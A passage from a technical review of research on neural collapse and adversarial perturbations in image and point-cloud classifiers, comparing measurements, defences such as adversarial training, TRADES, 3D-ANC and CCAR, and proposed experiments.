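The rows for a single layer come closest to a controlled test of the second statement. If the layer with the strongest collapse were the best target, the numbers would be lowest in the last column. On ResNet-50, however, the attack halfway through the backbone was stronger than the one at its end. On MobileNetV2, a compact network for small devices, the layer at the first quarter was the best target of the four. When layers were combined, access to the whole backbone gave the strongest attack on both networks, but that attack also used the earlier layers.

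These figures are for one target class, and some other classes were much harder to target from early layers. The auxiliary classifiers may also have put the late layers at a disadvantage, since Rossolini and colleagues warn that attacks on deeper layers are more prone to overfit when the attacker has few samples. FG-UAP's cosine loss needs no such classifiers and might favour the end of the network. Even so, the final layer was not the best single target in either of the two experiments that varied the layer while keeping the universal objective fixed.

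Experiments with image-specific perturbations show a similar pattern. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) searched pre-trained vision transformers for the layer where disruption does the most damage after fine-tuning. Networks trained with labels were most vulnerable in the middle and deep layers, while newer networks trained without labels were most vulnerable in the shallow layers. For one network trained with labels, the attack targeted the eighth of twelve blocks, well before the features that feed the final classifier.

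The late layers do matter to an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer. In the experiments of Rossolini and colleagues, perturbations computed on early layers rarely moved images into the target class, even when they caused errors on most of them. Only attacks that reached the last layers of the backbone moved a substantial share of images into the target class, and an attack on the logits did better still. When the target was the tench and the attacker had access to the first quarter of MobileNetV2, the perturbed images ended up mostly in unrelated classes such as "window screen" and "chainlink fence". An attacker can disturb the features using early layers, but can't tell from those layers which class the images will end up in.

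## What happens to the features of perturbed images

A fooling ratio records how often predictions change, but not where the features move. Two groups of researchers measured the features and reached seemingly opposite conclusions. Ye and colleagues find that collapse becomes stronger under their universal perturbation, while Su and colleagues find that it disappears under image-specific ones. Both use the same measure of variability collapse, but they sort the perturbed images into classes differently before applying it.

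### The collapse measure depends on the grouping

The measure is the usual one for NC1, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger})$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes and $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means. For each principal direction in which the class means differ, it divides the variance within classes by the variance between them, and then sums these ratios. The pseudoinverse $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ is zero in all other directions, so they don't contribute. Lower values mean stronger collapse.

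If each class in the earlier three-class triangle, with means of length 1, has two images whose features lie 0.1 to the left and 0.1 to the right of the class mean, then $\Sigma_W=\mathrm{diag}(0.01,\,0)$ and $\Sigma_B=\mathrm{diag}(0.5,\,0.5)$. The measure is therefore $0.01/0.5=0.02$. Doubling the offsets to 0.2 raises it to 0.08.

In this example, a universal perturbation shifts the features of all six images by $(1.2,\,0)$, which moves them into the region of class 1. An image-specific attack instead sends one image of each class to each of the two other clusters. The measure then depends heavily on whether the images are labelled with their true class or with the class that the network predicts.

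| Features | Grouped by true class | Grouped by predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| All shifted by $(1.2,\,0)$ | 0.02 | 0 |
| Each class split between the two other clusters | 6.08 | 0.02 |

The zero is an artefact of every image having the same predicted class. There is then only one mean, so $\Sigma_B$ and its pseudoinverse vanish, and the measure indicates perfect collapse even though the features still form three separate clusters. The value of 6.08 makes the features look less collapsed than they are, because they form the same tight clusters as before and only their labels no longer match.

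### One class takes most of the perturbed images

Ye and colleagues first counted how many perturbed images each network assigned to each class. Without a perturbation, each ImageNet class would receive about 0.1% of the images. The table gives the percentages for the most frequent classes under FG-UAP.

| Network | Top class | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 35.18 | 53.66 | 60.64 |
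| GoogLeNet | 82.15 | 83.71 | 84.49 |
| VGG-16 | 93.32 | 95.43 | 95.95 |
| VGG-19 | 93.45 | 94.28 | 94.78 |
| ResNet-50 | 51.24 | 82.77 | 91.64 |
| ResNet-152 | 86.42 | 91.51 | 93.16 |
| DeiT-Ti | 78.10 | 81.95 | 83.29 |
| DeiT-S | 63.79 | 72.40 | 74.12 |
| DeiT-B | 79.32 | 80.44 | 81.09 |

On all nine networks, the most frequent class was also the one the network predicted for the perturbation alone. It was brain coral on GoogLeNet and both VGG networks, and a different class on each of the other six.

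A perturbation can fool most images without sending most of them to one class. FG-UAP fooled both AlexNet and VGG-19 on 97.77% of images, but the most common predicted class accounted for 35% of images on AlexNet and 93% on VGG-19. In the simplex calculation, shifting every image's features by the same amount in the same direction sends all the fooled images to one class. On AlexNet, at least 64% of the fooled images were assigned to other classes, so either the perturbation shifted the features of different images differently or the class means were far from a simplex.

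Ye and colleagues then compared the collapse measure at the last layer before and after the attack and found stronger collapse for the perturbed images. They conclude that FG-UAP finds a new direction in feature space and gathers the features of natural images around it, so the differences between classes collapse as well.

Their choice of groups makes this comparison hard to interpret. They grouped the perturbed images by predicted class, and presumably the clean ones by true class. Grouping by prediction groups features by region, which produces apparent clusters even where none exist. For example, if features are spread evenly around a circle and the three-class network above divides them into its three sectors, the measure is 0.92. If the same features had labels unrelated to their position, the class means would nearly coincide and the measure would be very large. A fair comparison would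 group the clean images by prediction too.

Label dominance distorts the measure further. VGG-16 assigned 95.95% of the perturbed images to five classes, leaving about 2,000 images for the other 995, or about two per class. A class with a single image has no internal spread, and means computed from one or two images scatter widely, which inflates $\Sigma_B$. Both effects lower the measure.

However, shifting the features can also raise the measure. In the triangle, suppose that each class has thousands of images, and that one unusual image of class 2 and one of class 3 lie 0.3 to the left of their class means. The shift of $(1.2,\,0)$ is too short to change how these two are classified. Classes 2 and 3 then each keep one image, while class 1 contains three separate clusters, and the measure rises from 0 to about 2.2. If FG-UAP only shifted the features, the dominant class would likewise contain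 all the old differences between classes, and the measure could well have risen. Its fall is therefore some evidence that the features gather.

The repaired version of the collapse argument assumes that the perturbation shifts all features equally. The direct test would be to group the perturbed images by true class and compare the distances between their class means with those for clean images. If the distances differ, the perturbation can't be shifting all features equally.

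### The perturbation's own signal

Two other measurements support the view that the perturbation, rather than the image, determines the features. Zhang and colleagues (2021) averaged the logits over all perturbed images and found them roughly proportional to the logits for the perturbation alone. They describe the dominant class as a "pseudo-target" that the optimization finds by itself. The perturbation's influence on the network's response also grew with the fooling ratio during optimization.

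Because this result is an average over images, it is limited evidence that the features gather. Centred class means sum to zero, so with balanced classes the images' own contributions cancel in the average. If every feature were $m_c+s$, the average would be exactly $s$, however far apart the classes remained. The 2020 paper by the same group found correlations close to zero between single clean images and their perturbed versions, which is better evidence that the image's signal is lost.

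*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) measures the entropy of activity in the layers before the last, which indicates how undecided the network still is at each layer. Entropy was significantly lower for images with a targeted universal perturbation than for clean images. The paper attributes this to dominant features in the perturbation that make the network certain of the target class at earlier layers than usual. If this is correct, the gathering that Ye and colleagues observed at the last layer may begin well before it.

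### Why some classes dominate

None of this explains why more perturbed images are classified as brain coral than as another class. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, studied this question using recordings of spoken commands. Their small convolutional network sorts the recordings into twelve classes, such as "left", "stop", "silence" and "unknown", and classifies 85.5% of test recordings correctly.

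In nine of ten runs of an audio version of the 2016 algorithm, most of the fooled recordings were labelled "left" or "unknown". In the other run, 92% were labelled "up". When the algorithm was prevented from moving recordings towards "left", "unknown" dominated in nine of ten runs. When both classes were excluded, "up", "right" or "go" dominated instead. The average fooling ratio fell only from 37.9% to 34.9% with the first restriction and 33.8% with the second. A network therefore has several directions in which one class can dominate, though some work better than others. Recordings that already belonged to the dominant class almost never changed label, as the simplex calculation predicts.

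In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that dominant classes occupy large regions of the input space. Vadillo and colleagues tested this by classifying one million random inputs. The network classified all of them as "silence", which was never a dominant class in the attacks. The test is rough because random noise lies far from real recordings, and the size of a region near the recordings may matter more than its total volume.

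Vadillo and colleagues attribute this to the network being more sensitive to the patterns of some classes than to those of others. During the attack, three quantities rose together: the fooling ratio, the share of fooled recordings assigned to the dominant class, and the network's confidence that the perturbation alone belonged to that class. The average correlations between them ranged from 0.79 to 0.91. The researchers then optimized a perturbation without using any recordings, with the sole aim of making the network confident that the perturbation belonged to a chosen class.

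These perturbations were universal. They fooled the network on 32.6% of recordings on average when the chosen class was "left", 30.3% when it was "unknown" and 17–26% for the other classes. The network assigned between 83% and 96% of the fooled recordings to the chosen class. So any class can serve as the target, but the classes that dominate in ordinary attacks are also the most effective targets.

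A second experiment connects dominance to the shared boundary normals. Vadillo and colleagues computed a minimal perturbation for each recording, converted these perturbations into the frequency features that the network receives, and extracted their singular vectors. Used as perturbations, the first 50 vectors fooled the network on an average of 56.3% of recordings, compared with 18.7% for vectors derived the same way from random noise. For 62% of those 50 vectors, the network assigned more than 80% of the fooled recordings to "left" or "unknown". The directions that fool the network on many recordings therefore lead mostly to the dominant classes.

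This evidence comes from a single audio network, and Vadillo and colleagues did not measure collapse. But their explanation is based on how strongly the features respond to patterns in the input, so it can account for a preference that a perfectly symmetric simplex cannot explain.

### Image-specific attacks on collapsed networks

Su and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. They continued standard training for 400 epochs, well into the terminal phase, and repeated every experiment three times. At regular intervals they measured all four regularities on the training images, first clean and then with perturbations computed against the network at that point in training. The main attack was ten steps of projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255.

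As a control, Su and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 per pixel value. This noise is typically at least as large as the adversarial perturbation, which changes each value by at most 8/255. The noise had almost no effect on the simplex, and they omitted its curves from their plots because those were hardly distinguishable from the clean ones. With the adversarial perturbations, features grouped by true class showed neither variability collapse nor a simplex. Smaller budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 did less damage to this structure.

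When Su and colleagues grouped the perturbed images by predicted class, the mean feature vector of each group pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean mean of that class, though its length varied. The features had therefore not scattered at random. They compare the deviations in angle with 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, whereas two clean class means in CIFAR-10 are 96 degrees apart. Su and colleagues call this movement from one cluster to the direction of another "cluster leaping", and they also observed it on CIFAR-100.

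Part of this agreement follows from the grouping. A feature is assigned to a class only if it lies in that class's region, and features scattered evenly over a region of the simplex would also average to its central direction. So the means alone can't show that the features of individual images lie close to another class's mean.

In a better test, Su and colleagues used a targeted attack, perturbing every image of class $i$ to make the network predict class $i+1$, and every image of the last class to make it predict the first. The attack always succeeded, so every predicted class received the same number of images. The class means again formed the angles of a simplex and aligned with the weights of the target classes, but their lengths differed. The features within each class moved towards the correct vertex of the simplex but formed looser clusters instead of collapsing.

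### Early layers and perturbed images

Su and colleagues also followed the perturbed images through the network. In the early layers, clean and perturbed features had collapsed to the same degree. In later layers, only the clean features tightened around their class means.

A nearest-mean classifier shows how much information about the true class survives at each layer. It assigns each perturbed image to the class whose mean, computed from clean training images, is nearest at that layer. In the early layers of the networks trained on CIFAR-10, it classified about 40% of perturbed images correctly in both the training and test sets, compared with 10% for guessing. The complete network classified none of the perturbed training images correctly.

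This result shows that an ordinary attack changes the early features little relative to their spread, and that later layers turn this small change into a jump between clusters. It doesn't show that the early layers are secure. The attacker designed these perturbations to change the final output, and an attack on the nearest-mean classifier itself could do much more damage. The attacks of Rossolini and colleagues show that universal perturbations computed on early layers can cause many errors.

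Collapse is also strongest in those later layers, but this is not enough to show that collapse causes vulnerability, because amplification by successive layers would produce the same sequence whether or not the clean features collapsed. Su and colleagues leave open whether the weaker collapse in early layers itself helps or whether the features there are more stable.

### Reconciling the two sets of measurements

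Most of the apparent conflict between the two papers comes from which labels they used to group perturbed images. Su and colleagues first grouped them by true class, so an attack that sends dog images to several other clusters makes the class "dog" look widely scattered. Ye and colleagues grouped them by predicted class, which removes this source of spread. The same features can look destroyed or intact depending on the grouping, as the split clusters in the triangle do.

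Su and colleagues did not rely on the standard measures when they regrouped images by prediction. They warn that predicted classes can differ greatly in size or be empty, whereas the simplex of neural collapse assumes balanced classes. Ye and colleagues applied the measure to very unbalanced groups, with one class containing 93% of the images on VGG-16.

Labels don't explain everything, though. In the targeted attack, all images of one true class go to the same predicted class, so grouping by true or predicted class gives the same sets of images. The perturbed features were still more spread out than the clean ones. Image-specific and universal attacks may therefore really differ. An image-specific attack computes a separate perturbation for every image, and the images can end up at different distances along their target directions. FG-UAP adds the same strong signal to all of them, which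 could draw their features together.

The two studies also had different starting points. Su and colleagues attacked training images whose features had almost completely collapsed, so nearly any effective perturbation would increase the spread. The ImageNet networks in the other study probably had looser clusters, which left room for tightening. Testing a universal perturbation on Su and colleagues' networks, and measuring its effect under both groupings, would separate the effect of the attack from that of the data.

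### Whether the attacked images had collapsed at all

Neural collapse describes the features of training images, but an attacker usually wants to fool the network on new ones. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, distinguish collapse on the training set from two forms of collapse on new images. In strong test collapse, the features of every new image converge to the mean of the class that the best possible classifier would choose. In weak test collapse, they converge to one of the $C$ points, but possibly the wrong one. Both definitions require this convergence in the limit of endless training, for training sets of every size.

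Strong test collapse is practically impossible. If it held for a network trained on only ten images, that network's features would determine the best possible classification of any new image. Weak test collapse is possible in principle and would be enough for Ye and colleagues' argument, which requires the attacked images to have nearly identical features but not to be classified correctly.

Hui and colleagues looked for both forms of collapse by training ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, until the training error was zero and the loss close to zero. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the spread of the training features fell towards zero, but the spread of the test features did not under either definition. For the other combinations of network and dataset, they report results for the strong form, and the test features did not collapse in any of them.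 Even the training features kept a noticeable spread in some cases, such as VGG on CIFAR-10. Su and colleagues also found no collapse on test images after standard training.

Their numbers can't be compared directly with those of Ye and colleagues, because Hui and colleagues divide the total variance within classes by the total variance between them:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Ave}_{i,c}\,\|h_{i,c}-\mu_c\|^2}{\mathrm{Ave}_{c}\,\|\mu_c-\mu_G\|^2}.$$

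For the triangle, the ratio of totals is 0.01, while the trace measure is 0.02. More generally, for a perfect simplex whose spread lies in the same dimensions as the class means, the trace measure is $C-1$ times larger, or 999 times larger for 1,000 classes. Spread in other dimensions affects only the ratio of totals.

Collapse on training images and collapse on test images can change in opposite directions. When Hui and colleagues increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the test features became more compact and the training features less so. The statement that a more collapsed network is more vulnerable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which images are used to measure collapse.

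Later measurements suggest that complete collapse is uncommon in practice, even on training images. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracks the measure for a ResNet-50 on two photograph collections and for BERT, a language model, on two text collections, and finds no strong evidence of collapse on any of them within the usual number of training steps. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports a clear collapse on MNIST, where the spread of a class was on average less than a thousandth of the length of its mean. It contrasts this with large-scale training on ImageNet, where Papyan and colleagues still observed substantial spread using only 600 images per class, about half of those available. Modern training also adds strongly altered copies of the images, which increases the variation within each class.

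Collapse on the training set doesn't imply that new images will cluster by class. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that collapse also appears in networks trained on random labels, which contain nothing that could carry over to new images. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that training can produce both approximate variability collapse and a small test error, but the proof requires data whose classes are already well separated.

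Ye and colleagues appear to have measured collapse on ImageNet's validation images, which the networks had not been trained on, although their caption refers to training activations. They report values comparable to those in the original paper by Papyan and colleagues, and take this as confirmation that the features had collapsed. But that paper found considerable spread on ImageNet, so comparable values do not establish that the features of a class were nearly identical.

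Universal perturbations still fool networks on new images, as the 2016 experiments showed. An explanation based on collapse must therefore hold for the looser clusters that new images form, even though looser clusters make high fooling ratios harder to reach in the simplex calculation.

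## Experiments that change how the network is trained

Attacking networks that are already trained can show at most that collapse and vulnerability occur together. To find out whether one causes the other, researchers have to change one and measure the other. Su and colleagues measured how training for robustness, which greatly changes vulnerability, affects collapse. Other groups changed the geometry instead, either by imposing a simplex on the features or by replacing it with another structure.

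### Two ways to train for robustness

Adversarial training replaces every training image with a perturbed version that raises the network's current loss. With network weights $\theta$, loss $L$ and budget $\epsilon$, it solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathrm{Ave}_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The inner maximum is too hard to compute exactly, so the trainer approximates it with projected gradient descent. Su and colleagues took ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, computed new perturbations in every epoch, and updated the weights using only the perturbed images.

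TRADES, a method from 2019, keeps the clean image $x$ in the loss and adds a penalty for predictions that change under attack:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\bar x)\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another, and $\bar x$ is the perturbed image that makes this divergence large. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty and was 6 in these experiments.

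The two losses can rank networks differently. Suppose a network gives a cat image a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and an attack changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The adversarial training loss is $-\ln 0.6=0.51$, and the TRADES loss is $0.11+6\times0.23=1.46$. If another network gives 0.6 and 0.4 with or without the attack, both of its losses are 0.51. The TRADES loss is lower for this second network, even though it is less confident on the original image, because the attack doesn't change its probabilities.

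### Networks that collapse and resist attack

Su and colleagues trained the same two network designs with each method, again for 400 epochs. By the end, the adversarially trained networks classified every training image correctly, both clean and perturbed. Their features also collapsed. The measures of collapse fell for both kinds of image, although the features of perturbed images stayed somewhat more spread out around their class means.

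The clean and perturbed class means formed the same simplex. The angle between a class's clean and perturbed means grew early in training and then shrank towards zero. Su and colleagues explain this by the order in which the network learns. At first it has hardly any clusters for an attack to disrupt. Clusters of clean images then form, and attacks move features out of them until the network learns to keep the perturbed features in place too. By the end of training, even a classifier that just assigns each image to the nearest class mean withstands the perturbations. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and under attacks with a Euclidean budget.

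TRADES reduced both terms of its loss to zero on the training images, but the networks did not collapse in the same way as adversarially trained networks. On both clean and perturbed images, their measures of collapse were about ten times higher (higher values mean less collapse), and the class means did not approach a simplex.

The adversarially trained networks collapsed and were still robust to image-specific attacks on training images, so collapse alone does not make a network vulnerable to these attacks. Strong collapse isn't needed for robustness to them either, since networks trained with TRADES were robust without it. The earlier example of a feature extractor that outputs the class mean of the nearest training image was artificial, but adversarial training produces the same combination of collapse and robustness in ordinary convolutional networks. Standard and adversarial training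 must therefore differ in how they make the features respond to pixels, which the four regularities do not constrain.

On the test sets, however, the robustly trained networks classified fewer than 40% of perturbed images correctly, and the perturbed features formed no simplex. Collapse on test images was even weaker after robust training than after standard training. In the last stage of adversarial training, accuracy on perturbed test images rose even though the test-set class means moved further from a simplex.

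### What this implies for universal perturbations

Su and colleagues used only image-specific attacks, but their results still put a limit on universal ones. Adding the same pattern to every image is one of the options open to an attacker who may choose a pattern for each image. For any network,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{Ave}_i\,L\big(f(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)\ \le\ \mathrm{Ave}_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}L\big(f(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big).$$

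If projected gradient descent found the most damaging perturbations, no universal perturbation of size 8/255 can change any of the adversarially trained networks' predictions on their training images. The features of these same images collapsed, so collapse can't be sufficient for universal perturbations to exist within a given budget.

The limit is weak for new images. An image that withstands every permitted perturbation also withstands the universal one, so the fooling ratio can't exceed the share of images that some permitted perturbation can fool. On the test sets, that share is above 60%, which would leave room for a fairly successful universal attack. The usual budget for universal perturbations, 10/255, is also slightly larger than the one used to train these networks.

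These experiments also don't show whether more collapse makes a network more vulnerable, all else being equal. Adversarial training changes the sensitivity of every layer, which could easily outweigh any effect of collapse, whether that effect raises or lowers vulnerability. The most relevant test of Ye and colleagues' claim would compare networks that had standard training but collapsed to different degrees.

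### Defences aimed at universal perturbations

Universal adversarial training uses the left-hand side of the inequality as its loss. The trainer keeps one shared pattern and alternates between adjusting it to raise the loss on a batch of images and adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed batch. This is less demanding than ordinary adversarial training because the network only has to withstand one pattern at a time. The pattern keeps changing along with the network, unlike in the fine-tuning that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried in 2016, which used patterns computed beforehand and left VGG-F vulnerable to new ones.

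This loss has no term for the spread of the features or the angles between class means. Once the network classifies all perturbed training images correctly, greater confidence still lowers the cross-entropy, as in ordinary adversarial training. The last layer will therefore probably collapse, though the results for TRADES suggest that it may not. If it does, the defence works by changing how features respond to the pattern and leaves the geometry of the clean features unchanged.

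Democratic Training, from the 2025 paper whose entropy measurements appeared earlier, assumes a different cause of the vulnerability. It aims to prevent a few dominant features in a perturbation from deciding the prediction. The supposed weakness is in the layers before the last one, and training could remove it without changing how tightly clean images of a class cluster at the end of the network. Neither defence has to undo collapse to work, so the success of either would not confirm that collapse was the cause.

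### Imposing the simplex as a defence

In *3D-ANC*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) forced networks into the simplex as a defence, expecting this to make them harder to fool. If collapse caused vulnerability, it should make them easier to fool. Their networks classify point clouds, which are sets of points in three-dimensional space, such as those from a laser scanner. An attacker can move, add or delete points. Huang and colleagues noticed that the features of different classes overlapped in existing networks, and reasoned that small perturbations could easily move an object from one class into another.

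They replace the final linear layer with weights $w_c$ that form a simplex from the start. The feature extractor then has to learn features that fit these weights. For an object of class $k$ with feature $h$, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{E_WE_H}}\Big(\langle w_k,h\rangle-\sqrt{E_WE_H}\Big)^2,$$

where $E_W$ and $E_H$ cap the squared lengths of weights and features. The loss is zero when the feature has its full length and points exactly along $w_k$.

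Two additions address point cloud data, in which some classes are rare and others, such as desks and tables, look alike. Training can rotate the whole simplex to fit the data better while preserving its angles. After ten epochs, training also adds a term that favours features pointing towards their own class mean and away from the nearest other class mean.

Huang and colleagues tested three networks against nine attacks on ModelNet40, a collection of 40 object classes. Five attacks move points, add 256 points, delete 200 points, or use a generative network to alter the point cloud. The other four try to preserve the object's shape so that the changes are harder to notice. The table gives average accuracy in percent. "Best rival" is the strongest of seven other defences, which include the outlier filter.

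| Network | Attacks | No defence | Outlier filter only | Best rival | 3D-ANC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | five general | 39.5 | 45.6 | 47.9 | 78.8 |
| DGCNN | five general | 27.2 | 31.4 | 46.9 | 80.9 |
| PCT | five general | 47.5 | 53.6 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| PointNet | four shape-preserving | 24.7 | 43.7 | 54.9 | 63.6 |
| DGCNN | four shape-preserving | 22.5 | 30.5 | 49.9 | 54.8 |
| PCT | four shape-preserving | 32.3 | 41.5 | 49.9 | 56.8 |

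The filter column matters because 3D-ANC also removes outlying points before it classifies an object. On an unprotected network, the filter adds four to six percentage points of accuracy against the general attacks, so it can't explain the gains there by itself. Against the shape-preserving attacks on PointNet, it adds 19 of the 39 percentage points gained.

Most of the improvement comes with the simplex head. On PointNet, the fixed simplex head with its loss raised average accuracy under the general attacks by 38.1 points, and the full method raised it by 39.3. The term that tightens the classes improved robustness by 0.8 to 15.7 points in five of six comparisons across the three networks. In the sixth, on PointNet with a fixed simplex, it reduced robustness by 6.4 points. Clean accuracy on ModelNet40 rose slightly on all three networks.

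Taken at face value, this result contradicts the idea that more collapse brings more vulnerability, at least for image-specific attacks and their counterparts on point clouds. But its reliability depends on the attacks used, and accuracy varied widely between them, which the averages don't show. On DGCNN, accuracy was 80.4% under one shape-preserving attack but 31.9% and 28.4% under two others, and rival defences did better against both of those. Huang and colleagues also report no adaptive attack, meaning one designed specifically to beat the defence and its filter, and defences often look stronger than they are until they are tested this way.

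The experiment also doesn't isolate collapse. The new head brings a new loss and a cap on feature length, and either could affect how well existing attacks work. Huang and colleagues measured feature quality with the silhouette coefficient, which compares an object's average distance to its own class with its average distance to the nearest other class. Defences with a higher coefficient were also more robust on PointNet. But the coefficient can be high because classes are tight or because they are far apart, and in the simplex calculation these affect a universal perturbation differently.

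### Blocks in place of the simplex

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, share the aim of separating classes but describe the simplex as the wrong shape. They divide the last-layer features into equal blocks, one for each class, and penalize any activity outside an image's own block. If $\mathcal O_y$ is the set of features outside the block of class $y$, the penalty is

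$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal O_y|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal O_y}h_j^2 .$$

With six features and three classes, for example, class 2 is assigned the third and fourth features. An image of that class with features $(0.1,\,0,\,1.5,\,0.8,\,0.2,\,0)$ has a penalty of $(0.01+0.04)/4=0.0125$. The training loss is the cross-entropy plus three times this penalty. A ResNet-18 with 512 features and 100 classes has five features for each class, and images of a class can vary freely within those five.

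The contrast with the simplex is smaller than Samanta and colleagues suggest. Class means in separate blocks are perpendicular, and if they have equal length, subtracting the global mean turns them into a perfect simplex. For example, after centring, any two of the vectors $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ have a cosine of $-1/2$, as in the earlier triangle. CCAR fixes which features a class uses and permits some spread inside the block, but it need not change the angles that NC2 describes.

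CCAR also makes the classes more compact. On CIFAR-100, the ratio of between-class to within-class variance was 2.44 with CCAR and 0.77 with ordinary cross-entropy. Hui and colleagues use the inverse of this ratio, so by their measure the CCAR network is about three times closer to variability collapse. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the clusters also had smaller average radii with CCAR.

Samanta and colleagues tested robustness on this subset. CCAR was more accurate than the baseline under Gaussian noise and under the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss. Under projected gradient descent with 20 steps, CCAR and the baseline performed about equally. The 20-step attack is the stronger test, because a single-step attack works well only if the gradient at the clean image stays accurate across the whole perturbation budget.

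This is weak evidence on whether compact classes make networks vulnerable. Standard networks often lose nearly all their accuracy under strong attacks, which would leave little room for CCAR to do worse even if compactness were a serious liability. The attacked networks had also been trained with 40% random label errors, and ordinary training on such labels produces unusually untidy features.

The "certified robustness" that Samanta and colleagues derive doesn't close this gap, because it bounds changes in the features, not in the pixels. They show that a feature $h$ in its own block keeps its class if the change is shorter than the smallest value of $\langle w_y,h\rangle/\|w_y-w_k\|$ over the other classes $k$. If the weights and features have equal length and the classes lie along perpendicular directions, this bound is half the distance between two class means, as in the simplex calculation.

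### Optimizers as a control knob

None of these methods was designed to change only neural collapse, though changing the optimizer may come closer to doing so. Zhao and colleagues traced collapse's dependence on the optimizer to weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each training step.

Two widely used optimizers, Adam and AdamW, shrink the weights differently. Adam adds the shrinking term to the gradient and then rescales the sum separately for each weight. AdamW rescales only the gradient and shrinks the weights afterwards. This difference visibly affected collapse in Zhao and colleagues' small ResNet on Fashion-MNIST. Lower values in the table mean stronger collapse.

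| Optimizer | Spread within classes (NC1) | Departure from the simplex (NC2) | Mismatch of weights and class means (NC3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Adam | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

They explain the difference through the sum of all classes' weight vectors, which must approach zero for the weights to form a simplex. Under cross-entropy, the gradients for these vectors always add up to zero, so they don't change the sum. For example, with ten classes and equal initial scores, an image contributes $-0.9$ for its own class and $0.1$ for each of the nine others, for a total of zero. A simplified version of Adam and AdamW uses only the signs of the gradient. The contributions then become $-1$ for the image's own class and $+1$ for each of the others, for a total of 8, and the sum of the weight vectors grows.

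If weight decay is applied separately from the gradient, as in AdamW, it eventually balances this push, but the sum settles well away from zero. If weight decay is part of the gradient, as in Adam, it can flip some of the signs once the weights are large, and the sum can return to zero as the steps get smaller. Zhao and colleagues prove both results for a model with fixed, already collapsed features. With ordinary gradient descent, the sum shrinks exponentially under either form of weight decay.

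They also mixed the two kinds of weight decay while keeping the total constant. As the share of the Adam kind increased, the networks moved steadily closer to collapse, but their validation accuracy hardly changed. Two other training runs differed only in momentum, the fraction of earlier steps that carries over into the next. They reached almost the same training loss but different degrees of collapse. Pairs like these would be useful for an attack experiment, because neither accuracy nor training loss could explain a difference in fooling ratios.

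Changing how weight decay is applied affects some parts of collapse more reliably than others. Mixing the two kinds of decay mainly affected the simplex and the alignment of the weights, while Ye and colleagues' argument depends on variability collapse (NC1). In the AdamW run with the best-aligned weights, the spread within classes was only 0.01, less than in the Adam run in the table, although the weights still fitted the class means poorly. Experiments that use optimizers to vary collapse therefore have to measure NC1, because it can't be inferred from the choice of optimizer. Weight decay also acts on the early layers, where it can change how strongly the network amplifies a perturbation.

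A more direct approach is to change the geometry during training. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar, 2026) reports that its measure of how well a class represents a data point remains informative when collapse is explicitly suppressed. The paper studies memorization and generalization, not security, but an attack experiment needs the same kind of intervention.

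### Varying collapse and measuring universal fooling ratios

None of the results above compares universal fooling ratios across networks that have collapsed to different degrees. The earlier proposal to freeze a network's early layers and retrain the rest to different degrees of collapse would allow this comparison. A loss term that rewards or penalizes spread within classes could control how far each retrained copy collapses. The copies should have equal clean accuracy, and the researcher would measure NC1 on the images under attack as well as on the training images.

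The experiment would test each copy with the shared pattern computed from the frozen layers and with a universal perturbation optimized for that copy alone, because a real attacker would adapt to the network. It should include attacks on both features and logits, since an attack that relies on feature angles might work better or worse on tight clusters. Tracking how the features move would also show whether the retrained layers amplify the perturbation more in some copies than in others, which could explain a difference in fooling ratios.

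The repaired collapse argument makes a specific prediction for such an experiment. Take ten classes on a perfect simplex with class means of length $R$, and let the features of a class scatter around their mean with a standard deviation $s$ in every direction. A shared shift towards one class then carries the following shares of the other classes' images past the boundary with that class:

| Length of the shift | Tight clusters, $s=0.1R$ | Loose clusters, $s=0.3R$ |
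|---|---|---|
| $0.8R$ | 7% | 31% |
| $1.2R$ | 93% | 69% |

Whether collapse appears to protect or harm a network could therefore depend on the perturbation budget, so the experiment needs a range of budgets, for example from 2/255 to 10/255. If the repaired argument is right about collapse, the curve of fooling ratio against budget should become steeper as the classes tighten. If the curve moves sideways without changing its slope, differences in sensitivity are the more likely cause.

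## Comparisons of pre-trained models

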